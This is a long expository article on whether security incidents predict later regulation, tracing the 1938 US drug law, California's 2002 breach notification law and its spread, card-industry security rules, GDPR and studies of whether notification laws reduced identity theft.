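# How security incidents in earlier platform shifts predicted later regulation

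## What would it mean for a security incident to predict a law?

A security incident is an event that compromises a computer system or its data, or in which a system acts outside the limits its operators set. It is also a data breach if someone obtains data, usually about people, without permission. Legislators, regulators and companies have often written new rules soon after a well-known incident. For example, California passed the first breach notification law, which requires organisations to tell people when their data has been breached, after an intruder reached the state's own payroll records in 2002. Similar sequences followed as computing moved to rented servers, phones and software run by outside suppliers. These cases have encouraged the idea that a bad enough incident on a new technology predicts a law. Forecasters now apply that idea to artificial intelligence. Testing it requires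 defining what counts as a rule and what a forecaster claims by saying "predict".

### How each platform shift moved data and control

A platform shift happens when much of the world's computing moves to a new base. In one such shift, from the 1970s to the 1990s, companies and governments moved their records out of filing cabinets and stand-alone mainframes into databases that staff could search over a network. Credit bureaus, employers and shops came to hold identity numbers and account details for millions of people, many of whom had never dealt with them directly. A thief could now copy these records from a distance, and because the originals stayed in place, the people they described had no way of noticing.

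Cloud computing, which grew quickly after Amazon began renting out storage and computing power in 2006, split security duties between the provider and the customer. The provider owns the buildings and machines, while the customer decides who may open the files. The industry calls this the shared responsibility model. A customer who leaves a folder open to the internet can cause a data breach even when the provider's machines work exactly as intended.

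From 2007 on, smartphones put a microphone, a camera, an address book and a record of the owner's movements into one device. App stores then let thousands of small developers request access to all of it. Apple and Google, which control the phones' operating systems, gained the power to decide what an app may request.

Software as a service (SaaS) is software that a supplier runs for many customers over the internet. Customers give the supplier their data and often access keys to their other systems, so a single break-in at the supplier can affect thousands of organisations. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user with little supervision, add a further risk because the user also lets them act. An agent may send messages, run code or spend money with the user's permissions, and it can do harm even without an attacker.

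### What counts as a rule

Each platform shift exposed people to the mistakes of firms they had not chosen and could not inspect, which has long been a reason for making rules. At least six kinds of rules can follow an incident, and not all of them are laws.

| Kind of rule | Who makes it | Whom it binds | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | A legislature | Everyone within its terms | A breach notification law |
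| Agency rule | A regulator, using powers from a statute | The firms under that regulator | A deadline for listed companies to disclose a serious incident |
| Enforcement order | A regulator or court | The firm at fault | A settlement that obliges one company to run a security programme for years |
| Industry standard | A trade or standards body | Members, and firms whose contracts cite it | The card companies' security standard for shops that take cards |
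| Contract term | The two parties | Those parties | A clause that makes a supplier tell its customer of a breach within a set number of hours |
| Product default | The vendor | Users who leave the setting alone | Cloud storage that starts out private |

Whether incidents seem to predict regulation depends on which responses a study counts. A vendor can change a default setting within days of an incident and tell almost no one, whereas a statute needs a legislative majority and leaves a public record. A study that counts only statutes will therefore tend to find that incidents produce few responses, and slowly. Statutes also impose different duties. A breach notification law requires telling the people affected, while an incident reporting law requires telling a government body, whether or not the public ever finds out. Both depend on a trigger, the legal test for whether an incident must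 be disclosed to anyone.

### How an event reaches the agenda

The most widely used account of why some problems reach lawmakers comes from the political scientist John Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, by DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, explains that Kingdon pictured policymaking as three separate streams. The problem stream holds the issues that compete for policymakers' attention. In the policy stream, people inside and outside government work on ideas and solutions. The politics stream covers elections, interest groups and the public mood. An issue gets onto the agenda when people Kingdon called policy entrepreneurs join the three streams during a policy window, an opening that is often short. These people put time and money into a preferred solution and then show that it addresses a current problem.

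On this view, the solution often exists before the problem becomes urgent. One example is a bill that was drafted or introduced before the incident and helps a law to pass.

A sudden, harmful and widely noticed event, which political scientists call a focusing event, can open a window for new policy. Signé's *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (2026), summarising Thomas Birkland's 1998 research, explains that this does not happen automatically. Much depends on whether the public already cared about the subject, whether the causes and harms are clear, and whether organised groups are ready to press the issue. The harms of a data breach are often unclear, since victims may wait months to learn whether anyone has misused their details. The way people frame an issue also matters. Signé cites a 2024 study by Schiff, which found that public attention to AI on social media drew the attention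 of Congress when people discussed the economy, but not when they discussed ethics.

An incident can also put an issue on the agenda, and even prompt a year of hearings, without leading to a statute. Herweg and colleagues, whose 2015 model Signé describes, distinguish an agenda window, which produces a proposal, from a later decision window, in which vetoes and party numbers determine whether the proposal passes.

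### The elixir deaths and the drug law of 1938

Scholars of regulation also have a simpler account, which Carpenter and Sin call the tragedy narrative in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007). A dramatic event shows the harm an unregulated market can do, the public protests, and elected officials respond with a rule. The paper studies the United States drug law of 1938, which has become the standard example.

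In 1937, American medicines were governed by a 1906 act that did not require safety tests for new drugs. That June, according to Ballentine's *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (1981), a salesman for the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee reported demand for a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug used against streptococcal infections. The company's chief chemist found that it would dissolve in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. The company's laboratory checked the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance, and the company sent out 633 shipments of "Elixir Sulfanilamide". The elixir killed more than 100 people in 15 states that September and October.

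The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) assigned nearly all of its 239 field inspectors and chemists to the search, and with state and local help it recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons. The agency could seize the bottles only because their label was false, since "elixir" implied a solution in alcohol and the product contained none. If the company had called it a "solution", Ballentine writes, the FDA would have had no authority to ensure its recovery. The following June, Congress passed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which required proof of a new drug's safety before sale.

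Congress was already considering a new drug law before the elixir deaths. Cavers, a law professor who helped draft the original bill and admits to being a biased judge, recounts its history in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*. Senator Royal Copeland introduced the bill on 12 June 1933, more than four years before anyone drank the elixir. Drug makers, publishers and apple growers fought it through three Congresses. The Senate passed a version in March 1937, but the House had still not acted when the deaths began.

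The disaster seems to have helped an existing bill pass, but the part of the act that dealt with the disaster was new. Cavers thought it quite possible that the poisoning would have happened even if Congress had already passed any of the earlier bills, although the FDA would have had better grounds for seizure. After the deaths, Copeland and Representative Virgil Chapman each introduced a bill to keep new drugs off the market until the Secretary of Agriculture had cleared them, and the House committee added Chapman's version to the old bill. Cavers had also concluded that a full licensing system was not politically practical for the drafters of 1933, but the deaths seem to have made one part of such a system acceptable.

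The deaths affected one clause of the bill but had much less effect on the rest, where the old disputes continued much as before. Copeland had wanted the FDA to police drug advertising, but in March 1938, about five months after the deaths, the Senate agreed to leave that job with the Federal Trade Commission, which had lobbied hard to keep it. Meanwhile, apple growers, who feared limits on pesticide residues, persuaded a majority of the House committee to give the courts so much power over the new regulations that the Secretary of Agriculture said he would rather keep the old law.

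Public outcry is also hard to find. Cavers reports that the *New York Times* put the bill on its front page once in five years of debate, because of a disturbance in the Senate galleries. Five months after the bill was signed, consumer groups were still writing to the FDA to ask what had become of it.

Daniel Carpenter, who co-wrote the 2007 article, offers an explanation in his book *Reputation and Power* (2010). According to a former FDA employee who reviewed it for Asterisk, Carpenter argues that the agency and its allies in Congress were the main force behind the law because they shaped the public story of the deaths. The reviewer adds that the deaths drew little coverage until a report co-written by someone from the Department of Agriculture drew attention to one young white girl. The review also describes the victims as mostly African-American men, whereas Ballentine writes that many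 were children with sore throats. These descriptions are hard to reconcile, and the explanation for the thin coverage rests partly on the first. The argument about the agency's role has firmer support, since Cavers also describes officials who had campaigned for a new law since 1933.

The next large drug law showed the same pattern more clearly. In July 1962, a reform bill was failing in Congress when the *Washington Post* published the story of Frances Kelsey, the FDA medical officer who had refused to approve thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in Europe. Staff of the Senate subcommittee behind the bill had leaked the story. The harm had happened mostly abroad and over several years, but the bill's advocates chose the week it became news. The amendments passed by October.

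### Whether, when and in what form

A forecaster who read about the elixir in October 1937 would have had three separate things to predict, and the deaths were more useful for predicting some than others.

The deaths gave little new information about whether a law would pass. Cavers writes that in all five years there was seldom reason to doubt that some new law would pass, and anyone who followed the bill could have predicted one before the first shipment.

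The deaths may have done a good deal to speed up the law. Ballentine, writing for the FDA's own magazine, says that they hastened a stalled bill, and President Roosevelt signed it a little over eight months after the first public warnings. Cavers, who was closer to the events, credits them directly only with the new clause. The lag also depends on the starting point, since the same law took five years from the bill's introduction. Lag is usually measured from the public disclosure of an incident to the signing of a rule, with a second figure for when the rule takes effect. If a bill was already waiting, a short lag mostly reflects how far along it was.

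The deaths were most useful for predicting the form of the law. They pointed to a check on new drugs before sale, which no version of the bill had contained, but did not indicate who would win the argument over advertising. An equivalent forecast from a security incident would name the kind of rule, the parties it binds and what triggers it. A forecaster can be right about one of these and wrong about another. "There will be a law about this" is a claim about whether a law will pass, but readers often take it as a claim about what the law will require.

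### What would count as evidence

The elixir became famous because a law came after it. A test of prediction has to start with a list of incidents chosen using facts available at the time, such as the number of people harmed or records taken, before looking at what followed. In 1937, for example, FDA commissioner Walter Campbell complained of deaths and blindness from dinitrophenol, liver damage from cinchophen, and poisonings from thyroid and radium preparations. None of these had yet led Congress to pass a law, so the elixir would look like an exception on a 1937 list of drug disasters that included them.

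The list needs to include every incident that no law followed, because a sample of successes alone will always show incidents leading to laws. It also needs a comparison with quiet periods. If a statute followed five of fifty large data breaches within two years, and a statute on the same subject appeared in 4 per cent of comparable two-year periods without a breach, a statute would be two and a half times as likely after a breach. Yet a forecaster who predicted no statute after every breach would be right 90 per cent of the time. An argument that cites only one of these figures is misleading.

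Kingdon's framework does not provide this test by itself. DeLeo and colleagues found 334 journal articles from 2014 to 2022 that applied it, about two thirds of them on health, governance or the environment. They also repeat an earlier review's complaint that researchers in the field use the same vocabulary without sharing definitions. Loose definitions are a particular problem for forecasting, because a policy window is easy to recognise after a law has passed. Signé lists measurable signs that Paul Cairney and Nikolaos Zahariadis have proposed for each stream, including whether a proposal is technically feasible, what it would cost, whether the governing party "owns" the issue and how strong the organised opposition is. A forecaster can record such signs on the day of an incident and score them later.

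The last requirement is a plausible account of what would have happened without the incident. The best evidence for this is usually the text of bills that were already pending, along with their sponsors and how far each had got. If the final rule matches an earlier draft, the incident may have changed little except the date. A clause that appears only after the incident, like Chapman's, is better evidence of influence. Places that passed the same rule without an incident are also useful. A platform's growth can lead to both more incidents and more interest from legislators, so the two may rise together even if neither causes the other.

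As with the thalidomide leak, someone usually chooses when to make a computer security incident public, and the lag before a law is measured from that date. If the people who choose are also trying to pass a bill, the date partly depends on the bill's progress, so a short lag is weak evidence that the incident caused the law.

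## How did breach notification laws begin and spread?

On 21 May 2002, California told its 265,000 state employees that an intruder had broken into a payroll computer at the state-run Stephen P. Teale Data Center in Sacramento. The computer held their names, payroll deductions and Social Security numbers, the last of which American lenders use to check the identity of credit applicants. The state had known about the break-in for two weeks. By the end of September, California had the first breach notification law, and by 2018 every American state had one.

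### The break-in at the Teale Data Center

The intruder got in at the start of April. *California's Database Breach Notification Security Act* (Skinner, 2003) gives both 2 and 5 April as the date, and later accounts use 5 April. Staff noticed the breach only on 7 May, during routine maintenance. The office of the state Controller, California's chief financial officer, had the machine disconnected and called in a police task force on high-technology crime. The task force took over and told the data center not to report the breach during the investigation.

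The center's security was poor. The server the intruder entered sat outside the firewall and lacked a necessary software patch, which staff had installed on the other server that held payroll data. The center's director reported no evidence that anyone had copied the records, but told a Senate subcommittee that the state would probably never be completely sure.

There was little sign of harm to the employees. Witnesses told the state Senate that someone in Germany had tried to get into one worker's bank accounts, and that someone had tried to change the address on another's credit card account. Skinner describes a similar report of suspicious activity that nobody could tie directly to the breach. The known harm was very small compared with the elixir deaths of 1937. But the 265,000 employees included all 120 members of the California legislature, who each received the same form letter.

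### A clause that was already in a bill

The idea of requiring notice predated the breach. Joseph Simitian, then a first-term State Assembly member from Silicon Valley, described its origin in a talk printed in the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's *Security Breach Notification Six Years Later* (2009). In February 2002 he gave industry lobbyists a list of nine online privacy issues, including notice of breaches. He dropped that issue as too ambitious and settled on a modest bill requiring websites to post a privacy policy and follow it.

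Less than 48 hours before the deadline for new bills, Simitian asked two privacy lawyers for last comments. Deirdre Mulligan, who taught law at Berkeley, suggested adding a duty to tell people when someone gained unauthorised access to their confidential data. She called it a long shot. Chris Kelly, a former chief privacy officer at the internet company Excite@Home, expected industry to fight it hard, but thought it could at least be traded away in negotiation. Simitian added it and introduced the bill, AB 2297, the next day. The Assembly passed it with 41 votes, the minimum needed in a house of 80.

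Simitian was recalling events from seven years earlier and had a reason to claim some credit, but other evidence supports his main point. Carson reports in *California Sen. Joe Simitian hopes others pick up the privacy torch* that Mulligan remembered him seeking her advice before he proposed the law. A press release from Simitian's office at the time (2002) also described the breach bill as a companion to AB 2297.

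After the letters went out, Senator Steve Peace, who chaired the Senate's privacy committee, called a hearing on the Teale breach and decided to write his own breach notification bill. He then found that Simitian's bill was already headed to the Senate. Peace proposed that Simitian drop his clause and co-author a Senate bill. Simitian instead suggested two identical bills, one in each house, with each man co-authoring the other's.

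The deadline for new bills had passed, so Peace and Simitian both used a manoeuvre known in Sacramento as "gut and amend", in which a legislator replaces the contents of a bill that has already gone partway through the legislature. Peace used SB 1386, which he had introduced on 12 February and which had passed the Senate on 11 April. Simitian used AB 700, a bill about digital signatures that he had introduced about a year and a half earlier for the state's estate agents. It had proved unnecessary and was inactive in the Senate.

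Peace seems to have rewritten his bill before his hearing on 12 June. Plural Policy's *SB 1386*, a dated history of the bill, shows an amendment on 6 June, sixteen days after the state told its employees about the breach. On 14 June the mutual funds' trade body, the Investment Company Institute (2002), wrote to Peace opposing the duty to disclose breaches, so that duty was almost certainly in the text by 6 June.

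These dates could easily mislead a study that sorts bills by introduction date. SB 1386 and AB 700 were both introduced before the breach, AB 700 long before, but neither required notice until afterwards. AB 2297 was the bill that already addressed notice before the breach, and it went on through the legislature without the notice clause.

### What the breach added

An earlier bill containing the clause had barely passed the Assembly, with 41 votes. In August the Assembly passed SB 1386 by 78 to 0, and the Senate agreed by 39 to 0. AB 700 passed unanimously without debate. Simitian says the votes changed because every legislator had just been the victim of a breach and had learned of it late, and because the new bills also applied to state agencies, so Republicans who disliked regulating business could use them to criticize the bureaucracy.

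The comparison is imperfect because AB 2297 also contained privacy-policy rules, which industry lobbied against aggressively. Opposition to SB 1386 also lasted well into the summer. One Assembly committee passed it by only 9 to 3 in June, and another by 16 to 7 on 15 August. The unanimous votes came after a last round of amendments on 23 August, and Simitian says that resistance faded as he and Peace accepted changes. These changes narrowed the definition of personal information, protected companies from duties that local governments might add, allowed cheaper forms of notice for very large breaches and delayed the start date by six months. The breach probably made it hard for legislators to vote against some kind of notice law, while the companies it would cover had considerable influence over what it required.

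The Teale breach's clearest effect on the bill's text was probably the coverage of state agencies. AB 2297 dealt with commercial websites, so it had no obvious reason to cover the government. Most of the rest of the idea dates from Mulligan's suggestion in February. This is the opposite of what happened in 1938, when the elixir deaths added a new clause to a drug bill that was likely to pass in some form anyway. In California the notification clause already existed, but its sponsor had half expected to trade it away.

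SB 1386 would have done little about the Teale breach itself. The intruder went unnoticed for about a month, and the act does not require anyone to look for intruders. The state then stayed silent for two weeks at the request of the police, and the act allows such a delay. If the act had already been in force, the state might lawfully have sent the same letters on the same day.

### How SB 1386 works

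The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1386* (2002) applies to every state agency, and to any person or business, wherever based, that does business in California and owns or licenses computerised personal information. A company that only stores or processes data for someone else must tell the owner immediately after discovering a breach, and the owner must then tell the people affected.

The act covers a short list of data. Personal information means a person's last name with a first name or initial, combined with at least one of the following:

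- a Social Security number;
- a driver's licence or California identity card number;
- a bank account or payment card number, together with any code or password needed to use it.

The payroll file at Teale, with its names and Social Security numbers, fits the first item. A stolen list of names, home addresses and birthdays would not count. Paper records would not count either, because the act applies only to computerised data. Skinner describes a theft at Ligand Pharmaceuticals in San Diego, where a lab worker found old personnel files in a storage closet and used them to open 25 credit card accounts and charge $100,000 of goods. SB 1386 would not have required Ligand to tell anyone.

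The act requires notification when an unauthorised person has acquired unencrypted personal information, or when the organisation reasonably believes this has happened. An employee who obtains the data in good faith for work does not trigger this requirement. It applies whether or not the breach is likely to harm anyone.

Industry fought hardest over the words "reasonably believed". Businesses wanted a duty to notify only where there was proof that data had been acquired. Skinner explains that this would have made the act mostly useless, because the monitoring software of the time could show that an intruder had reached a file but not whether the intruder had copied it. The first real proof would often have been a case of fraud. The broader wording also makes good records more valuable. An organisation with detailed logs can sometimes show that an intruder never reached the personal data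 and avoid sending letters, while one without logs may have to notify everyone. But an organisation that never looks for intruders may never learn anything that triggers the duty. Skinner thought that courts might close this gap through ordinary negligence claims.

The act covers only unencrypted data, so a breach of encrypted data triggers no duty to notify. But the legislature did not define encryption, say how strong it must be, or specify whether the duty applies when a thief takes the key along with the data.

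An organisation must give any required notice "in the most expedient time possible and without unreasonable delay", but the act does not set a number of days. The organisation may first work out the scope of the breach and repair its system, and it may delay notice if a law enforcement agency finds that telling people would impede a criminal investigation. If letters would cost more than $250,000 or go to more than 500,000 people, it may instead send emails, post a notice on its website and tell the major statewide media, which made the largest breaches likely to become news.

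SB 1386 required notice to the people affected but no report to a regulator, so no agency would receive a list of breaches. Enforcement against businesses relied mainly on lawsuits, in which injured customers could seek damages and courts could order a business to comply.

Governor Gray Davis signed SB 1386 on 25 September 2002. AB 700 became law on 29 September, according to the California Franchise Tax Board's summary, *State Agencies Disclose Any Breach of Security of Computer Data Systems* (2002). Both took effect for organisations on 1 July 2003. The two nearly identical texts remained in California's Civil Code until 2008, distinguishable by a misspelling of "acquisition" in Peace's version, SB 1386.

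### ChoicePoint and the reach of one state's law

ChoicePoint, a Georgia company, held records on nearly every adult in the United States and sold background checks to employers and government agencies. Fraudsters posing as legitimate businesses became its customers and obtained names, Social Security numbers and credit reports. *Data Privacy and Breach Reporting* (Bingisser, 2008) dates the company's public announcement of the breach to 16 February 2005. The fraudsters did not need to break through a firewall, but the wording of the notification trigger in California's law does not depend on how an unauthorised person gets the data.

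ChoicePoint first estimated that the breach affected about 145,000 people, but it initially notified only the 35,000 who lived in California, the only ones whom a notification law protected. That difference is the best evidence that SB 1386 caused the disclosure. Joanne McNabb, who ran California's privacy office, said in the Pew Charitable Trusts' *California Law on ID Theft Seen as Model* that without the law the company "wouldn't necessarily have been telling anybody." The law also affected the reported size of the breach. Bingisser explains that the first estimate left out people whose data the fraudsters had taken before July 2003, when SB 1386 took effect.

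State attorneys general, the states' chief legal officers, then pressed ChoicePoint to give everyone affected the notice that California required for its residents. Bingisser counts letters from 38 of them, while the Pew report, written within weeks of the disclosure, mentions a coalition of 19. ChoicePoint agreed and notified the rest, which in effect extended the California statute to the whole country for this one breach. Bingisser thinks the company did so to protect its reputation, because no law outside California obliged it to.

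Other companies soon disclosed breaches of their own. Joerling (2010), in *Data Breach Notification Laws*, lists four in the following month:

| Company | What happened | People affected, as first disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of America | Lost a backup tape | 1,200,000 |
| PayMaxx | Exposed customers' data online | 25,000 |
| DSW, a shoe retailer | Hacking | 100,000 |
| LexisNexis, a data broker | Compromised passwords | 32,000, with 280,000 more added later |

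Commentators at the time credited the California law with prompting the LexisNexis disclosure as well. Some of these companies may also have found it easier to disclose their breaches after ChoicePoint had received the worst publicity.

Notification laws affect which incidents become public, which complicates any attempt to predict laws from incidents. ChoicePoint led many states to pass notification laws, but it became a public incident because one state already had such a law. One of Simitian's aims had been to prod other states and Congress into acting. The number of known breaches before July 2003 is a poor guide to the number that happened, and the rise in reported breaches in 2005 may partly reflect a change in who had to disclose them rather than a change in security.

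### From one state to fifty

Georgia legislators proposed a law based on California's within days of the ChoicePoint disclosure, and 26 states were considering notification bills that spring. Arkansas was the first to follow California, in March 2005. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Six States Enact Personal Information Security Breach Notification Laws* lists the next five as Georgia, Indiana, Montana, North Dakota and Washington. By October 2006, 36 states had a law. Joerling counted 46 in 2010, all but Alabama, Kentucky, New Mexico and South Dakota. Alabama and South Dakota were the last to pass one, both in 2018. Congress has considered similar bills since 2005 but has not passed a general one.

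The early laws differed in whom they covered. Washington's closely followed SB 1386, while Indiana's covered only state agencies. Georgia, where ChoicePoint was based, passed one of the narrowest laws. It applied only to companies in the business of selling personal information to others, so it covered ChoicePoint but not a shop or hospital that lost its own customers' data.

Legislators also disagreed about what should trigger notice. Arkansas did not require it if the company investigated and found no reasonable likelihood of harm to customers. Supporters of such tests argue that letters about harmless incidents cost money and frighten people needlessly. In Illinois, Representative Randall Hultgren made this case on the floor, and the state's Chamber of Commerce and bankers' association took the same side. Minutes later, the legislature passed a law without a harm test. The problem with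 a harm test is that the company must quickly judge what an unknown intruder intends, and it has an obvious interest in concluding that no harm is likely. Bingisser found that no state had given companies an objective way to make that judgement.

States that copied California's law also copied some of its gaps. In August 2006 the internet company AOL released the search histories of more than 650,000 subscribers without their names. A careful reader could identify some of them, but AOL had no duty to notify the subscribers because most state laws, like California's, defined personal information as a name plus something else.

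*Comparative Analysis of Data Breach Laws* (Hayes, 2020) is the most thorough study of how states copied these laws. Hayes read the laws of all 50 states and the District of Columbia as they stood at the end of 2018 and coded them for 121 traits, most of them yes-or-no. The laws share a basic structure but differ in the details that determine who is notified and when. The table compares SB 1386, as California passed it in 2002, with Hayes's findings.

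| Part of the law | SB 1386 in 2002 | The 51 laws at the end of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic test | Unauthorised acquisition of data | The same in 50 of the 51 |
| Delay for a police investigation | Allowed | Allowed in all 51 |
| Risk to the person | No test | Most require some risk of harm, misuse or identity theft |
| Stolen encryption key | Silent | 27 states require notice if the key went too |
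| Deadline | No fixed number of days | 16 states set one, from 30 to 90 days |
| Notice to the state | None | 32 states require notice to the attorney general or another agency |

Hayes counted the features the laws shared but did not trace who copied whom. She also compared the laws with a model bill first posted in 2006 by the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a business-backed group that drafts legislation for state lawmakers. Most of the bill's provisions appear in a majority of the state laws, but Hayes warns against taking this as proof of ALEC's influence. The dates suggest that California was the main source for the early laws, because states were copying SB 1386 in 2005, a year before ALEC posted its bill. The source of the later laws is less clear, since by then drafters could borrow from dozens of other states.

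A forecaster in February 2005 could therefore have predicted much of the text of the coming laws by reading SB 1386. The ChoicePoint fraud would have been a worse guide, because it pointed to checking customers' identities before selling them data, which most states did not require.

### From telling people to protecting the data

SB 1386 gave companies a reason to avoid breaches but did not specify how. The card companies had already begun setting security rules by contract. In December 2004, Visa, MasterCard and other card brands combined their separate security programmes into the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), which shops agree to follow in their contracts with the banks that process their card payments. Among other things, the standard forbids shops to keep the full contents of a card's magnetic stripe, its security code or its PIN data once the bank has approved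 a payment. A thief can use those data to make working copies of the card.

On 17 January 2007, TJX, the Massachusetts company that owns the clothing chains T.J. Maxx and Marshalls, disclosed that intruders had stolen card data. In Joerling's list of the largest breaches, it ranks first by a wide margin, with 94 million affected. A notification law did little about the main cost of such a breach, which fell on the banks that had issued the cards. They had to replace the cards and absorb much of the fraud, while cardholders were mostly protected from fraudulent charges.

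Minnesota passed the Plastic Card Security Act that May, making part of PCI DSS, the card industry's security standard, into law. The act barred businesses from keeping stripe data, security codes or PIN data after a payment went through, except that they had 48 hours for debit payments that used a PIN. It also added a right to compensation that applied to breaches from August 2008 onward, requiring a business that had broken this rule to repay banks for costs such as issuing new cards. California's legislature passed a similar bill the same year, but Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger vetoed it, arguing in part that the market had already assigned these responsibilities.

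Massachusetts went further in August 2007, when it passed its first notification law and told its consumer affairs office to write security rules. The office issued them in September 2008, postponed them several times after businesses complained, and brought them into force on 1 March 2010. The rules apply to anyone who holds personal information about a Massachusetts resident. They require a written security programme, secure logins, limits on who can open files, encryption, firewalls, current antivirus software, monitoring and staff training. Hayes ranks them with Oregon's as the most detailed in the country.

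Arkansas's first notification law, passed in 2005, already required businesses to keep reasonable security. Laws passed after the TJX breach were more specific. Minnesota named the data that a shop must delete, and Massachusetts listed the protections that a company must have. Other states later tied their laws to PCI DSS more directly. Nevada requires businesses that take cards to comply with the standard and shields those that do from liability, unless the breach came from gross negligence. Under Washington law, a careless card processor may have to pay banks for replacement cards, but complying with the standard reduces its exposure.

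Requirements to secure data spread much less widely than requirements to report breaches. Hayes counted only 16 states whose breach laws required reasonable security practices in 2018. A plausible reason is that notification is easier to write into law. A legislature can require it without defining good security, and it costs companies almost nothing unless they have a breach.

### The European version

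Officials abroad were paying attention to the American laws well before there was much evidence about them. Winn (2009) notes that New Zealand's Privacy Commissioner was reported in 2007 as saying, without citing any data, that such laws deter poor security.

The European Commission proposed a notification duty for telephone and internet providers on 13 November 2007, as part of a wider reform of telecoms law. A week later the British tax authority disclosed a data breach that affected 25 million people, according to Joerling's list. The disclosure came too late to have caused the proposal, but it may have helped it advance. The European Union adopted the duty in Directive 2009/136/EC and gave member states until May 2011 to write it into national law. Providers had to tell a national authority about every breach of personal data, and to tell customers if the breach was likely to harm their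 data or privacy. In 2013 a Commission regulation set a deadline of 24 hours, where feasible, for the first report to the authority.

The directive's preamble had already called for a similar duty in every sector. The Commission proposed one in January 2012, in its draft of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), again with a 24-hour limit. The final text, adopted in April 2016 and applied from 25 May 2018, allows 72 hours from when an organisation becomes aware of the breach, and a later report must give reasons for the delay. An organisation need not report a breach that is unlikely to put people at risk. It must tell the people affected only when the risk to them is high, and it is usually excused from this if the data were encrypted.

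The GDPR keeps several parts of the California design, including the special treatment of encryption and the rule that a company handling data for another organisation must alert that organisation to a breach. But SB 1386 required companies to notify the public and not the state, whereas under the GDPR most reports go to the regulator. Failing to report can bring a fine of up to €10 million or 2 per cent of worldwide turnover. Many of the breaches reported to the regulator are never disclosed to the people whose data they involve.

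## Did breach notification laws work, and how were they revised?

Supporters of notification laws expected them to reduce identity theft. People who received a letter could protect themselves, for example by freezing their credit reports so that a thief could not open accounts in their name, and companies would improve their security to avoid sending such letters. The most cited estimate is that the laws cut reported identity theft by about 6 per cent, but other researchers have found no effect, and the number of complaints is a poor measure of how much identity theft occurs. Legislators kept revising the laws during this debate.

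### One research team, two answers

In *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2008) made what they believed was the first attempt to measure the laws' effect on identity theft. They used monthly counts of identity theft complaints from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, grouped into six-month periods from 2002 to 2006. They compared changes in complaints in states whose laws had taken effect with changes elsewhere, allowing for differences in income, unemployment and population. The laws made almost no difference, with an estimated fall of 0.03 complaints per 100,000 people against an average of about 30.

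The published version, by Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), used data up to 2009 and reported an average fall of 6.1 per cent. An intermediate manuscript by Romanosky and colleagues, which puts the fall at 5.7 per cent, helps explain the change.

The main difference is probably the three extra years. At the end of 2006 only 28 states had a law in force, 16 of them for a year or less. By the end of 2009, 45 did. The 2008 estimate also could not rule out a modest benefit, because its margin of error ran from a fall of about 4 per cent to a rise of about 4 per cent.

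The researchers also changed their preferred measure from complaints per 100,000 people to the logarithm of the number of complaints, which captures proportional change. On the longer data, the old measure shows a fall of about 4 per cent, which is only marginally significant. The new measure shows a fall of 5.7 per cent, with a margin of error from 1.7 to 9.8. The switch does not fully explain the new result, because the team also tried logarithms in 2008 and got much the same result as with the old measure.

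The 2011 abstract describes the fall as one in identity theft "caused by data breaches", but the FTC's figures do not separate thefts by cause, so the percentage applies to all complaints. According to the same abstract, breaches cause up to 35 per cent of known identity thefts. If so, breach-related thefts would have to fall by at least a sixth to produce a 6 per cent fall overall. That is a large effect to expect from notification letters, because many people ignore them. Fewer than 10 per cent of the 163,000 people ChoicePoint eventually notified accepted its offer of free credit monitoring. Better security at companies could account for more of the fall, but a national company that improves its security protects customers in every state, so a comparison between states would miss much of the benefit.

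The researchers also checked whether states with more identity theft had passed their laws sooner, which would have distorted the comparison. They found that the amount of identity theft in a state did not predict when it passed its law.

### Comparing the laws by what they require

States passed their laws in different years, a pattern researchers call staggered adoption. A state that had not yet acted gives some idea of what would have happened elsewhere without a law. *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari, 2024) illustrates this by comparing Colorado, which had just adopted a law, with New Mexico, which had none. Between 2006 and 2007, complaints per 100,000 people fell from 92.5 to 89 in Colorado and rose from 83 to 87.5 in New Mexico. If complaints in Colorado would otherwise have risen as much as they did in New Mexico, the law prevented eight complaints per 100,000 people.

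This method has two problems. New Mexico may be a poor comparison for Colorado. And once most states have a law, a standard regression partly compares late adopters with early ones, whose own laws may still be changing behaviour.

Kesari used a method called synthetic control. For each state that adopted a law, he built a blend of states without one, weighted to match the state's complaint rate in the years before adoption. The estimated effect is the difference between the state's rate and the blend's after adoption. He used FTC figures from 2000 to 2020 and repeated the analysis for six separate provisions.

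| Provision | Estimated change in identity theft complaints |
|---|---|
| First notification law | −5.6% |
| Notice to a state regulator | −9.6% |
| Notice to credit reporting agencies | −7.7% |
| Fixed time limit for telling consumers | −9.3% |
| Notice if a thief also takes the encryption key | −11.5% |
| Right of customers to sue | −3.4% |
| No exemption for low-risk breaches | +4.9% |

The first row is close to the 2011 estimate, but the results varied widely, and complaints rose in some states, such as Texas and Florida, after they passed their laws. The other rows suggest that it matters who besides consumers is told about a breach. Most consumers do little when they get a letter, but a regulator can investigate and sue, and a credit agency can offer to freeze an account.

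The ranking of the provisions is less certain. States often add several requirements in one bill, and Kesari controls for matters such as age, education and internet access but not for the other provisions, so some of the effect he attributes to one requirement may come from another passed with it. The estimate for time limits is the least reliable, because those blends matched the real states least closely before adoption. Kesari reports that an earlier study by Sullivan and Maniff, with data to 2015, found the opposite for time limits, encryption rules and harm exemptions. Both studies found that notice to regulators and credit agencies was associated with fewer complaints, so that result has the best support.

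### What complaints cannot show

The FTC received about 248,000 identity theft complaints in 2005, while a survey it commissioned suggested there were 8.3 million victims that year. A study of complaints therefore covers only about 3 per cent of victims, and they are unrepresentative. About 45 per cent of victims in a government survey had an existing credit card misused, but such cases made up only about 11 per cent of complaints.

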